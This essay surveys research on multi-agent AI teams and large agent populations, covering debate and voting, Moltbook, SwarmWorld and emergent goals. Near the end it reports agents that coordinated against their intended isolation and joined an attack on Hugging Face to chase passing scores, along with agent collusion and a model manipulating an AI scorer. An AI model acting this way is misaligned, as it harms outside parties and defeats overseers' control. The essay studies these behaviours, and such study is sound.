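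Leaders can plan on a larger scale because many people respond to what they announce. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No motorist could have achieved this alone, but the government could. Its announcement worked because drivers who expect everyone else to keep right will keep right too. But if everyone expects a bar to be quiet, many will go and it will be crowded, so even a popular leader could not fix that problem by telling everyone when to go.

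The bar's owner could solve the problem by selling only 60 tickets. People who design rules often don't need to predict what any individual will do, just as the double auction works without anyone knowing what the traders will bid. But rules don't always help. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) varied the rules and the members' ability in simulated groups. Rules helped when they repaired a fault in how the group gathered or used shared information. They lost their advantage when the information was useless or impossible to check, or when more capable members could do the same job directly.

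An individual can plan effectively if their choices noticeably change the results they care about and if they can predict how others will act. The plan must also still work if others copy it. A farmer who plants onions because they are expensive may meet the first two conditions in an ordinary year, but if all the neighbours do the same, the price will collapse before the harvest. The farmer can avoid this by agreeing a price with a buyer before planting, and then no longer needs to guess what the neighbours will grow.

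## When do teams of AI agents outperform their members?

A typical team of AI agents consists of several copies of one language model, or a few different models, working on one task such as repairing a program. Unlike the agents in the bar experiments, these agents can usually talk to one another, and their developers decide which agents read which messages and which one gives the final answer.

Developers mostly choose among four arrangements. In the simplest, the agents answer separately and a program takes a majority vote. In a debate, they answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own for a few rounds before voting. In the third, a coordinator agent divides the task among the others and combines their results. In the fourth, no agent is in charge, and they all post their findings on a shared board that all of them read. Many teams mix these arrangements.

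### Why early gains from debate were doubtful

Early studies of debate found that teams beat a single agent, but the teams also did far more work. If five agents debate for two rounds, they produce ten answers, and in the second round each agent also reads the other four agents' answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a formula for the total number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If questions and answers are equally long, this debate uses as many tokens as answering the question 20 separate times.

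A fairer test compares the debate with a vote. In results by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, five debating agents 71.5%, and a majority vote on five separate answers 74.7%. Those were the debaters' own first answers, so the team would have done better to vote before any discussion. Across nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they had no advantage over a set of separate answers.

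Discussion can lower accuracy because agents sometimes abandon correct answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of becoming right, and a right agent has a 10% chance of becoming wrong. If 60% of agents start out right, 66% are right after one round (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1). If 80% start out right, only 78% are right afterwards. At these rates, discussion helps weaker agents, whose starting accuracy is below 75% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1)), and harms stronger ones. This calculation ignores that real agents also respond to how many teammates disagree with them.

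*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a team's score by the best score a single agent can reach with the same resources. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a gain from collaboration.

### A threshold of individual skill

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), by Kim, Gu and colleagues, is the largest controlled comparison. (This Kim is not the one who studied conversations inside AI models.) They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of team: separate agents, a debate, a coordinator with helpers, and a hybrid of the last two. All had the same instructions and tools, and a reasoning budget that averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

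An earlier, longer version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives average scores for each set of tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
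| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while a second reads the companies' official filings and a third looks at their operations. Crafting a stone wall is harder to divide this way. A single agent did it in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

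The team also had fewer tokens for reasoning on each turn. A single agent took about seven turns per task, and a team with a coordinator took about 28. With 4,800 tokens available, that left about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team.

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to all 260 results. The equation predicts that the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent's accuracy rises, reaching zero at about 45%. They tested this threshold on 16 pairings of a model with a type of task, either software repair or command-line work. It correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of the 16. The equation also correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of configurations they had held back.

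The table supports the threshold in one direction, since the coordinator never helped when a single agent scored above 45%. Below 45%, the coordinator helped greatly with one task, made no difference to another and worsened results on the third, although a single agent was about equally good at all three. A team can therefore help when a single agent is weak, but whether it does depends on the task. There are also exceptions above the threshold, since debating agents raised the score on office tasks to 66.4%.

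Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. Their equation explains only about 37% of the variance in performance on configurations left out of the fitting, and it predicts actual scores poorly on an unfamiliar kind of task. Each score in the 16 checks came from just 20 tasks, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points. They also fitted the final equation to all six sets of tasks, including the two used for these checks, so the checks were not fully independent. They tried teams of at most nine agents, mostly from a single model family, and did not tailor the instructions to each model.

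Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out a further weakness in the 45% threshold. The threshold comes from a term in Kim and colleagues' equation that makes extra agents help less as a single agent's accuracy rises. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the fact that results on the same set of tasks are related, that term was no longer statistically significant, though a single agent's accuracy still predicted how well a team would score. Chance can also create such a pattern, because luck on a set of 20 tasks can raise or lower the single agent's score and so make a team's advantage over it look smaller or larger.

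Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where agents talk to simulated customers of an airline, shop or telephone company. Their team had a coordinator who spoke to the customer, an agent who used the database and an adviser on company policy. On average, the team solved 28 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. In the two settings where the rule predicted a benefit, it did worse by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the coordinator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about, a serious flaw that makes the result better evidence about this team than about customer service in general.

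Kim and colleagues did not test voting among separate agents. In their study, a program only joined the separate agents' reports together, so the poor results of these teams are not evidence against voting.

### Three levels at the same budget

He and colleagues, whose proof about selecting among separate answers came up at the start, compare a team with as many separate agents as could run on the same number of tokens. A team reaches level 1 if it beats one agent, level 2 if it also beats a majority vote of the separate agents, and level 3 if its accuracy exceeds the chance that at least one of them is right.

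A team at level 3 must get some of its correct answers through interaction, because a vote or judge can only pick from answers the separate agents gave. A team that only reaches level 2 may still be useful, since nobody has a perfect way to select answers in practice.

He and colleagues gave teams of four identical agents three kinds of problem. In the first, every agent saw the same science question. In the second, a hidden profile, the shared facts pointed to a wrong option, and each agent privately held a few of the facts that pointed to the right one. In the third, the answer was spread across more documents than one agent could read.

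| Problem and arrangement | Team | At least one separate agent right |
|---|---|---|
| Same question: two-round debate | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| Divided facts: shared board | 36.9% | 70.0% |
| Divided facts: two-round debate | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Divided facts: agents pass on only their facts | 95.9% | 64.9% |
| Many documents: agents organise themselves | 20.0% | 17.4% |
| Many documents: three readers and a combiner | 93.0% | 17.1% |

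On the science questions, the debate did not clearly beat even a single agent. The researchers also used smaller models to try three earlier team designs on six tests in which every agent saw the same information. None of the designs beat a vote with the same budget.

When the facts were divided among the agents, the content of their messages mattered most. Agents that posted on the shared board often passed on conclusions they had drawn from incomplete facts, and their readers adopted those conclusions without seeing the missing facts. Agents that forwarded only the facts were right 95.9% of the time.

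The team succeeded by overcoming a handicap that the experimenters had created when they divided the facts. A single agent with the same budget and all the facts from the start was right 94.2% of the time. Such handicaps can also arise outside the laboratory, as the document problem shows. When agents chose for themselves what to read, they opened many of the same documents. In the designed team, three agents each read a different share and a fourth combined their findings.

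### Agents that build their own organisation

In another experiment, He and colleagues gave each of four identical agents the right to read only one message, but let the agents transfer that right to one another. In about a third of the runs, one agent became what the researchers call a hub, collecting enough reading rights to see every fact. Allowing transfers raised the team's accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, and a round of planning beforehand raised it to 82.2%. A team with a hub appointed by the researchers reached 86.3%.

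These agents formed a hub without being told to, but whether this happened depended heavily on the model. Of the six models tested, one formed hubs in 34.5% of runs, another in 4.5% and the other four never did. The self-organised teams also used as much computation as 21 separate agents, which kept them at level 2. About two thirds of their tokens went on negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. When the model first wrote instructions for its own team, it described the same kind of hub, and accuracy reached 87.9% with less than half the tokens.

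He and colleagues also trained each generation of agents on the successful work of the one before. An automatic check selected this work, for example by simulating a plan to see whether it succeeded. On a block-stacking planning test, teams improved from 61.3% to 95.0% in four generations. Individual agents improved too, and the share of correct first drafts, which each agent wrote alone, rose from 37.1% to 67.2%. Part of this gain may have come from shorter reasoning, because fewer agents ran out of tokens before they finished.

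The result was different when the facts were divided among the agents. Over five generations of training, teams improved from 50.9% to 88.6%, while an agent working alone stayed below 18%. Before training, the team scored 15 points below the chance that at least one agent working separately was right. The fifth generation scored 23 points above it, at little more than half the cost. Training agents on their own solo work helped much less, because the team members had learned a skill that is useful only when working with others. The scores are probably too high, because the researchers used the same 200 problems to choose between candidate generations.

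### Learning how to work together

A team can also improve without any change to its models. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built a team from OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The team practised on 15 problems from a mathematics competition. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcripts, identified what had gone wrong and proposed new ways to organise the discussion. One had every agent check a step in another agent's argument. Another had o3-mini and Claude recalculate any step where DeepSeek disagreed with them, because DeepSeek sometimes noticed cases the others had missed but also made errors.

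The researchers kept the ten most useful strategies and made no further changes. On each new problem, the team ran all ten, and o3-mini chose among the resulting solutions. The researchers tested this team on five sets of mathematics and physics problems, and built a second team from three other models for science, general knowledge and logic.

| Average accuracy | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
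|---|---|---|
| Strongest member, one answer | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| One model playing every role, similar budget | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Three copies of one model, same strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| Perfect selection among members' own answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| The team | 66.7% | 72.8% |

By Fan and colleagues' ratio, the first team gained about 14% from collaboration compared with a single agent on a similar budget, and the second team gained only 1%.

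On one problem, all three members of the mathematics team first gave wrong answers. O3-mini had found the right method but miscounted. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked the correction, and the team gave the right final answer, 3,840.

The team's lead over perfect selection is less decisive than it looks, because this standard is easier to beat than He and colleagues' level 3. The team held ten discussions per problem, but the perfect selector could choose only among the members' individual answers. Level 3 would have allowed as many separate answers as could be generated with the tokens the team used. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one of three attempts will be correct 49% of the time, and at least one of 30 almost always will be. On the 2024 competition problems, a plain vote on ten answers by one model scored 75.8%, above the 73.3% for perfect selection.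 The team scored 84.7%, so it had a real advantage over voting, but we can't tell whether it would have reached level 3.

The knowledge team's difficulty was choosing among its solutions. At least one was right for 87.9% of problems, but the team picked a right one for only 72.8%. Pappu and colleagues suspected that correct reasoning is easier to recognise in some subjects than in others. To measure this, they showed ten other models pairs of the teams' solutions, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the models picked the right one. The more often the models picked correctly on a set of problems, the more the team tended to improve on its strongest member, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight sets.

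Psychologists studying human groups had proposed the same idea decades earlier. It makes sense, because everyone can check a miscount once a teammate points it out, while a plausible but false claim about chemistry may persuade the whole team. But the researchers used only eight sets of problems and did not test whether making solutions easier to check would improve a team's performance.

### What a team needs

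The three studies disagree less than their main findings suggest, because their teams had different opportunities to benefit from working together. In He and colleagues' study, the best teams passed facts to agents who lacked them. In Pappu and colleagues' study, every agent saw the whole problem, so the team had no facts to share and gained by correcting mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, many teams had little opportunity to do either.

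Sharing facts can greatly improve a team's results because separate attempts do little to make up for missing information. Suppose three agents each see a different one of three light switches and must say whether an odd number are on. One agent, or two who share what they see, can only guess, but all three together can be certain. In a less extreme case, an agent with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly will almost certainly do so at least once in five separate attempts. If missing facts reduce that chance to 2%, five attempts will produce a correct answer less than 10% of the time, and only communication will help much.

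Even when a team's members all have the same facts, the team can gain if they make different mistakes. Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies scored 10.7 points less than the mixed team, and slightly less than one o3-mini playing every role. The gap with the mixed team probably exaggerates the value of variety, because the strategies assigned roles to suit that team's members. Variety can also lower scores. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator, the teams scored 12.6 points less on average than teams of only strong models. As with averaged estimates, a member with independent errors helps only if it isn't too inaccurate.

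A team has less to gain when a single agent is already strong, but 45% isn't a fixed limit. On the 2024 competition problems, the strongest member of Pappu and colleagues' team was right 64.4% of the time, and the team still gained 20 points. Whether a gain is worthwhile also depends on how many tokens the messages use. The self-organised hubs would have reached level 3 if the other agents had not used tokens while waiting.

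None of the three studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. Pappu and colleagues chose older models because newer ones solve most of these problems alone. Tests that are too easy for one agent can't show whether a team would help with harder work.

### Is the ability in the members or in the organisation?

We can separate the effect of a team's organisation from the effect of its members by changing one and keeping the other fixed. With the same four agents and the same facts, accuracy was 36.9% when the agents used a shared board and 95.9% when they forwarded only facts, so the organisation explains the whole difference. But when six models received the same rules for transferring reading rights, only one often formed hubs, and that difference comes from the members.

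Members also contribute more to a team than their skill at solving problems alone. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were instructed to help their teammates, in a setting where helping had no downside, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. This resembles the disputed finding that a human group's general ability is only weakly related to its members' IQ.

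A single agent can also get some of the benefit of a team's organisation by playing every role itself. When o3-mini did this with the learned strategies, it scored 58.7%, compared with 48.8% for the strongest member's single answers. That gain is more than half of the team's 17.9-point advantage, although some of it came from extra computation, since voting on ten answers was enough to reach 55.4%. In the knowledge team, one model playing every role recovered nearly all of the advantage. Much of what these teams learned was therefore a good procedure for checking work, which one agent can follow about as well as three. But an agent working alone cannot use documents it has no time to read or facts that only others hold.

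## Do large populations of AI agents develop intelligence or aims of their own?

The teams in the last section had a handful of agents, and a developer gave each team its task. Much larger populations of AI agents now exist, and in some of them nobody assigns the work or decides who reads what. Evans and colleagues compare such populations to corporations and states, which act in ways no member fully controls, and suggest that something similar could arise among billions of interacting human and artificial minds. To judge this, we need to know whether a population can do more than its members can, and whether it ever pursues aims they don't have.

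### Two million agents that seldom reply

Moltbook, which Evans and colleagues see as an early glimpse of this future, is a social network for AI agents. More than two million agents write posts there and comment and vote on each other's posts. *Superminds Test* reports an experiment in which researchers added their own agents to Moltbook, made to look like ordinary users, to post problems with known answers.

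The researchers used three kinds of problem, so that results on the easier ones might explain a failure on the hardest. The hardest were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects. The second kind were school maths problems with the necessary facts in separate comments. For example, one post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while other comments gave the number of games per year and the points per game. The easiest was a counting game, in which an agent only had to read the last number and post the next one.

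| Task | Posts | Posts with no replies | Results where agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 4 of 35 posts received a correct answer |
| Maths with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued the count |

Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% of the exam questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. When the questions were posted on Moltbook, agents correctly answered only 0.19%, mainly because they ignored most of them. They replied to 1.6% of the posts and got 11.4% of those right. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had skipped as many questions, it would have scored about 0.3%.

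On the 35 questions that attracted comments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven right, GPT-5.2 got five and Moltbook got four. We can't conclude much from such small differences, because GPT-5.2 got only three of the same 35 right in another part of the study. But the discussions clearly added little. Judged as a whole, the comments arrived at the correct answer only three times, and about three quarters of them were superficial or irrelevant. Many agents praised the question or called it interesting.

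On the maths problems, the agents could pool facts when they tried. Eleven of the 12 attempts were correct, although no single comment contained enough information to solve the problem. But few agents tried, which seems typical of the whole site. Popular posts attract more replies, but those replies rarely get replies themselves. Even among the most popular posts, the average thread was only 1.5 replies deep.

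The researchers conclude that size alone doesn't make a population intelligent, and that Moltbook's main problem is how little its agents interact. The experiment supports this, but it is better evidence about Moltbook than about what two million agents could do. No agent worked on most of the questions, but agents weren't required to answer, and people on a social network would probably also scroll past an exam question.

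### A world that keeps what agents build

Agents have more reason to pay attention to one another if they can use what others have made. In August 2026 Pal, Wang and Buehler published SwarmWorld, an experiment of this kind. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of initially identical language-model agents shared a simulated world containing materials, where they designed devices and wrote programs to control them. The simulation determined whether a device worked, so agents couldn't succeed just by persuading one another that a design was good. It also tested the devices under new disturbances after the researchers removed the agents.

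The agents built up technology over time. They worked on devices together, and read and reran control programs that others left behind. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing device, not when another agent told it about one. Agents also specialised as explorers, builders, caretakers or coordinators, although nobody assigned these roles.

The researchers compared this society with the best result from many attempts by agents that searched separately. The society developed a wider range of technology that withstood disturbances better, but it had no clear advantage in producing the single best device. The paper calls this a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026).

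A calculation shows why both results could be true. Suppose a settlement needs a pump, a furnace and a store, and each agent has an independent 10% chance of building each one. An agent alone in its own world has a 0.1% chance of building all three, so with 100 such worlds, the chance that at least one has all three is only about 10%. If the 100 agents share one world, it will almost certainly contain all three. But if we only want the best pump, we can pick it from 100 separate worlds just as well. Sharing might even reduce the variety of designs, because agents who have all seen the same early pump may try to improve it instead of inventing another.

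SwarmWorld is a better example of group-level adaptation than Moltbook. Its devices hold much of what the agents have learned, so later agents can build on earlier work they took no part in. SwarmWorld had far fewer agents than Moltbook, so its success can't be due to size. The lasting devices probably helped, but the two populations differed in too many other ways to be sure.

### How a population settles on a convention

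Populations of agents can also reach agreement when nobody has asked them to. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. The researchers gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. Agents then took turns seeing all the others' choices and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and received no reward for agreeing.

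The researchers tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Most tended to switch to the more popular option, so a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed. The researchers call the strength of this tendency the "majority force", and it differed between models. The same mathematics describes how the atoms in a magnet line up.

In the simplest model of this kind, m is the lead of the more popular option, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. An agent then chooses the popular option with probability

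(1 + tanh(βm)) / 2

where β is the majority force. The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when the input is large. A small lead is therefore multiplied by about β each time the whole group chooses again. If β is more than 1 the lead grows, and if β is less than 1 it shrinks.

Suppose 60% of a large group starts with option A, a lead of 0.2.

| Round | Share choosing A, β = 2 | Share choosing A, β = 0.5 |
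|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 52% |
| 3 | 93% | 51% |

Real groups also have a size limit, above which agreement becomes extremely unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups.

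This doesn't make the larger groups more intelligent, because neither option was correct and a group could achieve nothing beyond agreement. De Marzo says the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Conformity is useful when any shared choice will do, such as which side of the road to drive on. De Marzo also warns that a group of agents could reach a harmful state by conforming, even if each agent behaves as its developers intended.

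### When a group settles on an error

Conformity matters more when one answer is right. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to predict from tests of one agent at a time whether a group would settle on the truth. The groups were 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which judged whether claims about climate change were true. In each of eight rounds, every agent read messages from some of the others and then answered again.

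Fukushima first asked single agents 31,824 questions while varying the messages they saw. Their answers followed a simple rule. An agent starts with a leaning that depends on how the claim is worded, and each message pushes it towards one side. We can measure the leaning and the pushes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the agent will answer correctly, where 0 means a 50% chance. The more messages an agent reads, the less effect each one has.

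Fukushima used this rule to predict that if agents read fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources on average, the group could not settle on the wrong answer, however it started. Agents who read less rely more on their own leaning, which the prediction assumed was clearly towards the truth.

The prediction failed. In 1,414 group runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the right answer, so that a majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time, the group settled on that answer in only 28–45% of runs.

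The rule was sound, but the claims in the group runs gave agents a weaker leaning towards the truth than the claims Fukushima had used for the prediction. For example, suppose an agent reads 12 messages, six on each side. In the single-agent tests, each correct message then added about 0.23 to the log-odds and each wrong one subtracted about 0.39, so the 12 messages together lower the log-odds by about 0.96.

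| Claim | Log-odds before reading | Log-odds after reading | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim behind the prediction | 0.94 | −0.02 | about 50% |
| Claim with a weaker leaning | 0.40 | −0.56 | 36% |

An evenly divided group would stay roughly balanced on the first claim but drift towards the wrong answer on the second. When Fukushima entered the correct leaning for each claim, the same rule reproduced the groups' behaviour.

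Wrong messages had more influence because affirmations swayed this model more than denials did, and nearly all the claims were false, so affirming them was wrong. To check this, Fukushima negated four of the false claims, making them true. The groups affirmed these claims too and were now almost always right, so they had been affirming claims whether or not they were true.

The method worked better on a second small model, Qwen3 8B. For eight claims, each tested at two levels of reading, Fukushima predicted whether the group would always end up right, always end up wrong, or end up one or the other depending on how many agents started out right. The prediction was correct in 15 of 16 conditions. Where the outcome depended on the starting number, the predicted tipping point was off by four percentage points on average. Fukushima chose the claims by a rule fixed in advance and used no group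 results in the calculation, but later refined the calculation, so this wasn't a pure forecast. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no clear preference for affirmations when Fukushima tested it alone.

This result fits the individualist view, because the behaviour of single agents explains what the group does. But checking only whether single agents tend to be right would have been misleading. On the four claims in the first group runs, an agent that had read nothing had an estimated 54–63% chance of siding with the truth, yet the groups usually settled on the error. To predict the group's answer, Fukushima also had to measure how agents responded to one another.

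### Group abilities and group goals

When a group settles on an error, the error isn't its goal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use termites to distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A colony can build a mound but a single termite can't, so building mounds is an emergent capability. The mound is also an emergent goal if assuming that the colony wants one predicts its behavior very well, even though it makes little sense to say that a single termite wants one.

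A population of AI agents could develop collective intelligence without aims of its own, or the reverse. Hammond and colleagues imagine separate tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Together, the tools might be able to design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. The combined system would then have a new capability, even if it did only what its user asked.

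As an example of an emergent goal, they imagine moderation bots on a social network. Each bot tries only to keep users engaged or to filter out content users dislike, but together the bots gradually shift users' political views. This would be a serious harm, but we would need more evidence to call it a goal. Suppose the bots' choices stopped affecting anyone's politics but still kept users engaged. If the bots carried on as before, the political shift was a side effect. If they changed their behaviour until views began to shift again, the bots together would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for a goal, even though no single bot had been given that goal.

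In 2025 Hammond and colleagues described collective agency among advanced AI agents as a speculative subject and knew of no examples of it. Researchers have since observed group behaviour in experiments that nobody asked the agents to produce, but most of it has a simpler explanation than the group having a goal of its own.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied agents that competed for resources, passed work along a chain or made decisions together. The agents often conformed to one another or coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, even though they had not been instructed to. Safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent this.

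Collusion between AI agents can harm everyone outside the group without the group having a goal of its own. Suppose two AI sellers each pay £5 for an item and charge £10, and each sells 50 a week, for a profit of £250. If one cuts its price to £9, it takes all 100 customers and makes £400 that week. If the other matches the price the next week, each then makes £200 a week. Over ten weeks, the seller that cut its price first makes £2,200, but it would have made £2,500 if both had kept to £10. Each seller therefore has its own reason to keep the price high, which can explain the collusion without supposing that the pair wants anything.

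### Cooperation without knowing about one another

Agents can even help one another without any sign of a common aim. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a place to save notes. All four shared this storage, but the instructions described it as being for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

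Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. In one run, the problem was to multiply the sum of the digits of 861298 by the sum of the digits of 659838. The first agent had only 861298 and the second only 659838. The first saved its result, 34, and the second saved 39. Each then looked at the notes again, found the result it was missing and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

The researchers built two versions of this experiment independently. With shared notes, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but they never did with private notes. The behaviour also depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note fell from 50 of 50 to one of 50 in both versions. The agents still looked at the notes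 once at the start, before their partner had saved anything, but they didn't look again.

Some models always saved notes and others never did, regardless of how advanced they were. But when another agent's note was visible, agents read it in almost every run.

Each agent's own task, together with the shared notes, explains this apparent teamwork without a group goal or even a wish to cooperate. One agent explained that it was saving a known result because the other number was missing, and it might have done the same alone. The tasks also made the missing number easy to recognise, since both agents had the same names for the two halves.

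### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work on several large projects, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

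These agents had a common project in a much stronger sense than the pairs that found each other's notes, because they knew about one another, discussed what to do and assigned tasks. They also reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues judged a similarly capable agent would probably not have reached alone. The group therefore seems to have had an emergent capability.

The case for an emergent goal is weaker. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and each of these agents wanted a passing score and saw the common project as a way to get one. This fits the first of the four ways a group can look purposeful, where the members already share a goal. The attack was a new idea that came out of their exchanges, but the agents who joined it thought it would be useful. By contrast, the worker-owners in the discursive dilemma bought a device that none of them thought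 they should buy.

The agents who risked their own tasks are harder to explain, because an agent that wanted only to pass should not have accepted a likely failure to help others. Part of the answer is that recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, who had less to lose. One recruiter told another agent that it could no longer score anyway. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". That inclination belonged to the individual agents, though it had no effect until they met.

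A project that continued regardless of who took part would be better evidence of a group goal. Here the evidence is mixed. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, many of them soon after they arrived, so the project did attract new members. But activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. A group with a firm goal of its own might have replaced them. However, the attack had produced little that helped the agents with their scores, so a group pursuing the goal sensibly might have given up then too.

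In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents behaved as a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, while members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and create lasting institutions. Morris points out that the agents invented commands such as "HOLD" and "VETO", and made identity badges when impostors appeared.

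This distinction is useful because the incident clearly involved more than agents copying their neighbours. Morris goes further and says the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. Their written reasoning does refer to a "collective", but language models learn from human writing, which is full of people talking about their groups this way. The agents' reasoning shows that they could think about the group, which may be enough to explain how they organised, but it isn't evidence that the group had a mind or a goal apart from theirs. If anything, calling them a tribe supports the view that the goal was shared, since people in a tribe usually know and accept its goals.

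### Better agents or better institutions?

Developers usually try to make AI safe one model at a time. In a common method, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it can't work for billions of interacting agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which means designing roles and rules for groups of agents and people. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. They argue that an agent's identity should likewise matter less than whether it can perform its role.

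They also want AI systems to check one another. For instance, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could review risk assessments made by the government's AI. People would also keep roles in these institutions. The aim, as in a constitution that divides power, is to prevent any person or machine from regulating itself.

Several of the experiments support part of this argument. Huang and colleagues found that safeguards on individual agents weren't enough. In the experiment with shared notes, giving each agent private storage ended the coordination without any change to the models. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat shared storage as a communication channel, keep agents' storage separate and log how agents use it. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they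 can build reputations, but note that an agent could also gain a reputation for carrying out threats.

Institutions can also make a group more capable. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes groups of 10 to 17 agents that use prices to decide which agent should help with a problem. On a set of maths problems, the accuracy of a group built on Llama 3.1 rose from 15.9% to 57%. But institutions that make a group more capable also make it better at any harmful work it takes on. The July agents divided labour, invented commands and checked identities, which helped them carry out the attack.

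Institutions also need members who do their jobs properly. An AI judge may have the same weaknesses as the agents it judges, and extra judges that run on the same model may add little, because their errors are likely to be correlated.

Agents can also try to manipulate AI overseers. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents about how people manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score well. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it believed the scorer was another AI, and never when it believed people would score the reviews. Because the training had shown the model how to manipulate a scorer, we can't infer from this experiment how often other models would try it. The result does show that replacing human judges with AI can change how an agent behaves.

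Supporters of training individual agents can also point out that the July agents were already under a rule, since OpenAI meant to keep them apart. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Agents that reliably acted on this judgment would have refused, and enough refusals would have left the coordinators with no one to assign work to.

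Evans and colleagues are right that good individual behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result for the group, but they underestimate how much an institution depends on its members. Whether it helps more to change the group's rules or the agents' training depends on the cause of the problem. If each agent leans towards the truth but discussion leads them into error, having them vote before the discussion may be enough. If they already share a harmful aim, better organisation may only help them achieve it. Researchers could compare the two remedies by putting the same agents under different rules, and differently trained agents under the same rules, then measuring how often each group does harm.
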